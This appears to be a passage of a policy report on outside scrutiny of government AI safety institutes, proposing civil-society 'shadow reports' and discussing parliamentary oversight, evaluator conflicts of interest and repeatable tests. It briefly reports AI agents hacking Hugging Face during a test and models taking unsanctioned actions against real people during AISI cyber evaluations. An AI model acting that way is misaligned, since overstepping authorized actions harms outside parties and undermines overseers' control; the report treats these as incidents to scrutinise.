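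More governments may soon rely on AISI. By 1 December 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham had offered its expertise to other countries and given it the job of publishing proposed international standards, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. One of his four proposed guardrails for AI would let independent experts check developers, but none would let anyone check the institutes.

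### Who examines the institutes at home

In Britain, parliamentary committees have done the most to examine AISI. In July 2026, the Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI, business and work. The request went unconfirmed for almost two months, and AISI then offered a date when members would be away. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, complained to de Zoete that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". The committee holds the government to account for its spending and policy in this area. An outside group without that authority could presumably wait longer.

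AISI appeared before the committee on 13 October. Members first heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, then questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, partly about how they work with AISI. AISI and senior officials came last (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026)). This order let members ask AISI about what the companies had said, which a written report can't do.

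The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, listed ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of a legal power to obtain models and the lack of independent checks on developers' safety claims. The committee recognized AISI's expertise but noted that its work depends on voluntary cooperation and access to talent. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee recommended a separate regulator that could demand independent verification and stop dangerous training or deployment. AISI would supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide what risks to accept.

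With such a regulator, AISI would depend less on developers' goodwill. But the committee focused mainly on the companies, and most of the ten gaps it listed concern what companies may do. Whether AISI's tests are good and whether its staff have conflicts of interest are separate questions.

In the United States, members of Congress began asking in August 2026 why the center had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. The White House didn't answer AP's specific questions about the center. On 3 August it had announced that a voluntary framework for testing advanced models was final, but it didn't disclose the document, the measures it would use or the starting date (Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) warned that customers might turn to Chinese models if a "black-box" government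 process could suddenly cut off American ones. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates asked Trump to publish the framework. Without it, outsiders can't check whether the government applied its own tests properly.

Journalists have found out several things that the institutes hadn't announced. AISI confirmed Beaumont's appointment a month after he started, and only because Transformer asked. AP learned of the reporting arrangement with the White House, and Politico learned of the request to withhold models. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) asked whether AISI was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. Much of this reporting relies on anonymous sources, so readers can't easily check it. Journalists are also more likely to notice that a director was sacked than that a test was badly designed.

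Auditors have been less visible. *Science and innovation*, a list of work by Britain's National Audit Office, includes a financial audit of the science department's accounts for 2025–26. Such an audit checks whether the accounts are sound, not whether AISI judged a model fairly. The office does not appear to have studied AISI separately.

Research bodies have looked more at the institutes' powers than at their conduct. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued in 2024 that AISI's reliance on voluntary access was a weakness and that AISI needed legal powers. The parliamentary committee largely agreed two years later. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, an American legal institute, told AP that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy. He thought this overshadowed risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

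Freedom-of-information requests to the two institutes seem to have added little so far, and it is hard to find one that led to a significant public disclosure. Both countries' laws let officials withhold commercially sensitive and national security information, which probably covers much of what developers give the institutes. Requests for staff conflict-of-interest rules, or for a list of companies with access agreements, might do better because they needn't involve information about any model.

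### People who examine companies instead

METR, Apollo Research and the Future of Life Institute are better known for examining AI developers. METR measures the length and difficulty of the tasks a model can complete on its own. Apollo Research looks for signs that a model deceives the people who use or test it. The Future of Life Institute publishes the AI Safety Index, which grades companies on their safety practices.

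Some of these skills would also be useful for examining institutes. An experienced evaluator can tell whether a tester gave a model enough time and the right tools to show its abilities. Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluation, gave AP the example of an agent that books a flight. A test that checks only whether the booking went through can miss a serious mistake in an earlier step. Staff at METR or Apollo could ask whether an institute had examined the whole sequence of steps. The Safety Index would need different questions, but its method of comparing organizations' practices could also be used to compare institutes' rules on staff moves and publication.

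However, these groups have their own ties to the companies. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests by the companies or by outside testers they have chosen. This claim overlooks testing by the government institutes, but companies can restrict an outside evaluator's access or stop using that evaluator. The federation proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. Such a body might also help a group that wanted to examine an institute, because the group would depend less on any one company.

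METR and Apollo Research have both needed access from developers to test unreleased models. In August 2026, METR published an investigation of the OpenAI agents that had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July. METR could hardly have reconstructed what the agents did without OpenAI's cooperation. Close ties to a developer can give an evaluator evidence that nobody else could get, but also a reason to be careful about what it says.

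Evaluators also have personal and financial ties to the companies and the institutes. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded before he joined the US institute. If METR had reported on that institute while he was there, it would have been assessing the work of its parent organization's founder. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was an early investor in Anthropic, one of the companies in the Safety Index. Neither tie shows that a judgment was biased, but readers should know about both.

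The institutes have some influence over the evaluators too. METR and Apollo Research have worked with AISI, and AISI funds outside research on AI safety. The network's new guidance also includes advice for outside evaluators on how to do their work. An evaluator that criticised AISI might therefore be criticising a partner, a possible funder and a co-author of the guidance for its own field.

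## The arguments for and against shadow reports on AI institutes

Nobody appears to have proposed in print that outside groups write shadow reports on government AI institutes. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) came closest in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, where they suggested that the network could admit civil society organizations as observers. Observers would join working groups and offer expert advice, but they would have no formal part in decisions and would not assess any member.

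Other writers have proposed official reviews for which an NGO might one day write shadow reports. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes an international organization that would set standards for advanced AI and might monitor whether countries meet them. One model for this organization is the Financial Action Task Force, whose members review one another's rules against money laundering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses a similar idea for the computing power behind AI. Both proposals concern a country's rules for AI rather than its AI institute's independence from developers.

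Most proposals for outside checks on AI concern companies. At a panel covered in Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026), Shana Mansbach of the think tank Fathom proposed that governments authorize independent organizations to verify AI systems. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) recommends that institutes review the work of outside auditors, whereas in a shadow report outsiders would review the institute. If auditors and institutes reviewed each other, both would have a reason to be lenient. The anti-corruption review doesn't let two states review each other.

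The term "shadow report" is already used in AI policy. Access Now's *AI Action Summit* describes a coalition's shadow report on a US Senate plan for AI, though that report responded to a policy paper. Outsiders have also assessed institutes without using the term. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the accountability of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) as "adequate" because AISI publishes more than any voluntary scheme, but finds that the arrangements assume cooperation and make no provision for a hostile party. In 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* questioned the institutes' reliance on testing models, after its researchers spoke to dozens of people who work on evaluation.

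Outsiders do criticize AI institutes, but nobody does so regularly or in a common format. The arguments for regular, standardized reports are mostly inferences from human rights and anti-corruption reviews.

### Few qualified reviewers, and most of them partners

Suppose governments set up a peer review of AI institutes and drew the reviewers by lot, and Belmark, which has no institute, had to review Arland's. In the anti-corruption review, a Belmark lawyer could at least read Arland's statute. In the AI review, he would read that Arland's testers had found no sign that a model could help someone make a pathogen, but he wouldn't know whether they had tested the model well enough to find out. An outside evaluator could tell him what to ask the testers.

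Many governments would be in Belmark's position. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the specialist nonprofits and government-backed institutes that evaluate the safety of the most advanced AI probably have only a few hundred full-time staff doing this work between them. AISI alone has more than 100 technical staff. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 30 provisions that require a national authority to evaluate AI, and another 23 that create institutes, toolkits or similar arrangements but put no obligation on anyone. A government can pass such a provision long before it hires anyone who could judge another country's tests.

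Governments that do have the skill tend to be partners of the institutes they would review. Britain and the United States planned at least one joint test as early as 2024, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several national institutes also use Inspect, AISI's open-source software for running evaluations. If Inspect had a flaw that made models look less capable than they are, a reviewer who used it might repeat AISI's mistake.

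AI institutes could review each other more leniently than states do in the UPR, where many speakers have no close tie to the state under review. The institutes' network has only ten members, and they all work together. This is only a guess, since no reviews of institutes exist.

### What outsiders can test again

Outsiders can repeat some of an institute's tests once a developer has released the model. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute made parts of its evaluation software public, in addition to Inspect. An outside team can use these tools to run the same tests with the same settings and compare the scores.

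Suppose Arland's institute reports that a model solved 30 of 100 hacking exercises. A university team gives the released model more attempts and better tools, and it solves 55. Luck could easily explain a rise to 36, but is very unlikely to explain a rise to 55. The team's result would suggest that the institute hadn't drawn out the model's full ability. But the developer might have improved the model in the meantime, or the exercises might have ended up in its training data, so the team would need to record which version it tested and try some new exercises.

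A lower score from outsiders would be less informative, because developers often give institutes versions without safeguards, while the public version may refuse to attempt a hacking exercise. Outsiders are therefore better placed to show that an institute missed a danger than that it exaggerated one. Their reports could help check whether an institute is too lenient, but they won't help a developer that thinks an institute has treated it unfairly.

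An institute can also cause harm through its own tests. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations during its cyber tests, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). AISI said it had changed its procedures. It deserves credit for disclosing the incident, but an institute more worried about its reputation might not have. Outsiders could ask whether the new procedures were adequate, and ask other institutes whether anything similar had happened to them.

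### No official review, standard or calendar

There is a serious objection to shadow reports on AI institutes. In the UPR, shadow reports work mainly by getting another government to repeat their point. A report on Arland's police reaches governments that will question Arland on a known date, but a report on its AI institute would have no such audience.

A national parliament could partly take the place of the reviewing states. In Britain, where a committee has already questioned AISI, NGOs could time a report for the next hearing or for the institute's annual accounts. Members could then put the report's findings to the director, who would have to reply. This would work less well in the United States, where members of Congress have asked about the American institute's silence with little visible result.

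Outsiders already publish comparisons in AI policy without waiting for an official review. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses public searches to grade AI governance in five tiers, each with written conditions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies' safety plans. It gives OpenAI and the Korean company Naver 90 per cent on whether the board has a risk committee responsible for AI safety, and no other company more than 25 per cent. Such scores are easy to compare, but they mostly reflect what an organization has written down. An institute could get a high score for a conflict-of-interest policy that its managers ignore.

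Governments also haven't agreed what makes an AI institute independent. In CDT's *Civil Society Communique* (2023), civil society groups demanded that research meant to inform AI policy have "unambiguous independence from industry influence". Any institute that gets its models through voluntary agreements would probably not meet that standard, so reviewers couldn't use it to tell a careful institute from one captured by industry.

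*Who Can Say No?* (2026) makes a more usable proposal, for an independent body that would judge answers to questions about who controls advanced AI. A good answer would include a named person, a date and a number. It would also include a case in which someone had used the power to stop or an outsider had tested it, or an acknowledgment that neither had happened.

The same approach could work for institutes. NGOs could ask who can block a publication. Readers would not need to agree on a definition of independence to see that "the ministry's top official, who has done so twice since March" answers the question and "we have robust internal processes" does not.

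### Evidence that outsiders can't see

The "fire alarm" argument for shadow reports is weaker for AI institutes. People held for a week in Arland know how long they were held, but someone harmed by an AI model has no way of knowing that an institute weakened a warning about it. The institute's staff might know, but AISI's staff are under strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI also keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies.

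Outsiders can get round some of this secrecy by using what developers publish. Many developers release a system card with a new model, which describes the model's abilities and how they tested it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* compared the institutes' contributions listed in two of these cards, OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable. The cards listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none from the US center. This is useful evidence about what each institute contributes, although the developer chooses what to include.

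Institutes could also publish more without exposing secrets. Adan and colleagues list several kinds of information that institutes can share with one another at very little risk, including how a country set up its institute, which models it thinks need testing, and what it counts as an AI incident. Most of this would probably be safe to publish as well.

None of these sources would show whether an institute had softened a finding. A shadow report might even do harm if it gave an institute good marks on everything outsiders could check and readers took those marks as proof that nothing was wrong. The authors would have to list, next to the marks, what they couldn't find out.

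Legal protection for whistleblowers would probably reveal more than better research methods would. Renaissance Numérique (2025) surveyed 44 civil society organizations about ten ways of governing AI, and whistleblower protection was among the options with the strongest support.

### Reporters with ties of their own

The best evaluators often have ties to developers or to the institutes, but much of a shadow report doesn't require an evaluator. A lawyer can request the publication rules, and a journalist can trace where senior staff worked before. Only the repeated tests require specialists, who could work on only that part and disclose their ties. An evaluator with ties to AISI might also be a good judge of an institute in Asia.

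A longer-term answer would be to create evaluators with fewer ties. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* proposes a network of research institutes at universities or nonprofits, with their own computers and stable funding free of commercial pressure. The institutes would test models and publish the results. They would still need developers to give them access to the models, and developers often don't give full access to outsiders they have no relationship with.

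Companies could also misuse shadow reports. A developer that found an institute too strict could pay a friendly think tank to accuse the institute of bad science. In the UPR, governments use groups they control to submit praise. With AI institutes, the greater risk may be criticism with a hidden sponsor, so shadow reports should list their funders even when they criticize an institute.

### Could criticism cost an institute its access?

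Adan and colleagues warned that companies might be less willing to agree to testing if they knew an institute would share the results more widely. By the same logic, a developer might hold back a model if it feared outside critics would obtain the institute's files. A report based on public sources shouldn't cause that problem, since it would contain nothing the developer had shared in confidence.

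If a shadow report embarrassed the institute into stricter testing, the developer might also respond by sharing its next model late or offering it to a more accommodating government. But an institute that can keep its access only by testing leniently already has the problem a shadow report is meant to expose. A legal power to obtain models, which a British parliamentary committee has found lacking, would make the institute less dependent on developers' cooperation.

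No public case tests this objection. Outside criticism doesn't seem to have contributed to AISI's access problems of September 2026, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri say lasted 17 days.

Criticism is perhaps more likely to make institutes publish less. AISI publishes a lot, which gives critics more to examine, whereas the US center has stopped publishing its assessments. If a shadow report listed twenty complaints about AISI and three about the US center, AISI's managers might decide it was safer to stop publishing. Civil society groups can reduce this risk by asking every institute the same questions and counting a refusal to answer as a finding.

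### A shadow report on an invented institute

Suppose Arland's AI institute has 60 staff and voluntary agreements with three developers. Last year it published evaluations of six models. A lawyer, a journalist and a retired evaluator decide to write a shadow report on it, and start with eight questions.

| Question | Where to look | Can they answer it without the institute? |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop it publishing a finding? | Its charter, ministers' answers in parliament, access agreements | Partly; the agreements are probably secret |
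| How many models did it test before release? | System cards, the institute's own reports | Partly; some tests may appear in neither |
| Which models did it ask for and not get? | Letters to parliament, press reports | Only if someone discloses a refusal |
| How many findings did it change at a developer's request? | Drafts and correspondence | No |
| Which senior staff have worked for developers, left for them or held their shares? | Staff pages, appointment notices, declarations of interests | Mostly |
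| Who pays for it? | Government budget, annual accounts | Mostly; free computing or model access may not appear |
| Can others repeat its results? | Published tests, released models | Yes, for those tests and models |
| Have its tests harmed anybody outside? | Incident statements, affected organizations | Only if someone discloses the harm |

The shadow report finds nine system cards that mention testing by the institute before release. The institute has published only six evaluations, so it has released nothing on three models. This doesn't prove that anyone suppressed a bad result. The group writing the report sends the institute a draft and asks for an explanation.

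The institute replies that two of the evaluations contain details about pathogens, and that the developer of the third model gave it access only four days before release, which was too short for a proper test. The shadow report's writers hadn't known about the four days until the institute answered their question. A member of parliament could easily raise this with the developer.

They also ask how many of the nine evaluations changed after a developer had read the draft, and how many of those changes corrected factual errors. A high number wouldn't necessarily be bad, because a developer may spot a real mistake. When the institute declines to answer, they print the refusal and point out that the two numbers would have revealed nothing about any model.

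Public sources already answer some of these questions for the real institutes. For example, Transformer reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration stopped the US center from publishing its assessments. A month earlier, the Commerce Department had removed a web page about the center's agreements with developers. Because public sources can disappear, anyone planning a shadow report may want to save copies.

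On 30 November, the British prime minister's office published a letter in which the AI Security Institute (2026) warned that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported. This shows that AISI can deliver an unwelcome message in public when the prime minister wants it published, but not what would happen if he didn't.

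Information on staff is easier to find. The AI Security Institute states on its website that its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. A UK government transparency page lists the interests of the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, and describes an agreement, in place since June 2023, that restricts his investments. According to The Star, Hogarth was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest.

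It is harder to establish that an institute was refused access. AISI's director wrote to a committee chair about Mythos 5.1, but ministers have never confirmed that AISI lost access more widely, according to The Indian Express.

Some of these questions are also worth asking before a government creates a new body. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* discusses a Google proposal under which companies would submit models for review up to 30 days before release. The proposal left open who would pay for the reviewing body, whether companies could refuse it access, and how many of its findings might be classified.

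### Three ways to organize outside scrutiny

Arland is a free-standing report by three authors. If governments created a peer review of AI institutes, outsiders could also send submissions to the reviewers, or some outsiders could join the review team.

| | Free-standing public report | Submission with a guaranteed annex | Cleared experts on the review team |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has to exist first | Authors and money | A peer review whose rules require the annex | A peer review, security clearances and probably developers' consent |
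| Evidence available | Public sources and repeated tests | The same, plus the institute's self-assessment if the rules make it public | Possibly drafts, access agreements and classified findings |
| Who could block it | Nobody in advance, unless a court intervenes | Governments when they write the rules, but not the state under review | The government that grants clearance |
| What readers can check | Nearly everything | Nearly everything | Little beyond the conclusions |

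Civil society groups could start a free-standing report now, without any government's permission. But the institute and its ministers can ignore it. The groups would also have to find a new audience for each report, which is hard for a small group without press contacts.

A guaranteed annex would give every reviewer the outside report. In the anti-corruption review, the government under review decides what goes into the new annex. A rule for AI institutes would have to remove that government control. For example, the secretariat could attach every submission that met a deadline and a word limit, and the government could add a reply but not remove anything. Reviewers might then receive many submissions from trade associations and groups loyal to the government, so each submission should state its funders and methods on the first page.

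Cleared experts are the only outsiders who might learn whether an institute had softened a finding. Mint reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a similar suggestion to place independent evaluators inside AI companies. But a government could choose agreeable experts or withdraw the clearance of a difficult one. The experts would also have to keep most of what they saw secret, so the public would have to trust them much as it now has to trust the institute.

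Clear terms could make that trust easier to justify. *Who Can Say No?* suggests testing the independence of its proposed body by asking who can remove a member and who pays them. The same questions would apply to cleared experts. The experts could also agree in advance on a few numbers they may publish, such as how many findings changed after a developer's comments and how many days of access the institute had to each model. An expert who disagreed with the team's report should be free to say so publicly, even if the reasons had to stay secret.

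### Using the venues that already exist

Digital rights groups already send submissions to the UPR and could include a paragraph on an AI institute. But the UPR deals with human rights obligations, and independence from AI companies isn't one of them. A submission would fit better if it were about what an institute chooses to examine, or harm its tests had done to someone's privacy. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* finds that AISI's change of name from "safety" to "security" removed civil society's concerns from its remit. That finding could support a recommendation that Britain test advanced models for discrimination. The issue would have to share a ten-page summary with prisons, asylum and every other issue. The United States has also stopped attending its own reviews.

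The UN also has a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created in 2025 together with a scientific panel of 40 experts. NGOs can take part in the dialogue, but no government has to defend its institute there. The panel summarizes evidence on AI and doesn't review institutes. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI’s Preliminary Report* argues that the panel's claims about what AI can do rely heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. Outside groups could send the panel the results of repeated tests, which would be useful whether or not anyone reviews the institutes.

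The institutes' network would be a better place for questions about test quality, because its members understand them. If the network adopted the observer seats that Adan and colleagues proposed, observers could ask each member for the low-risk information on that paper's list and publish a table showing which members had answered. This wouldn't need a new treaty, but the members would have to agree to admit observers, and could exclude a group whose table they disliked.

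Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and the prime minister wants members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI, according to 10 Downing Street. Since governments haven't agreed the text, NGOs can still ask for a sentence on the institutes. A modest request would be a promise to publish each institute's rules on conflicts of interest and on who may block a finding. This would give NGOs writing a first shadow report an agreed standard to work from.
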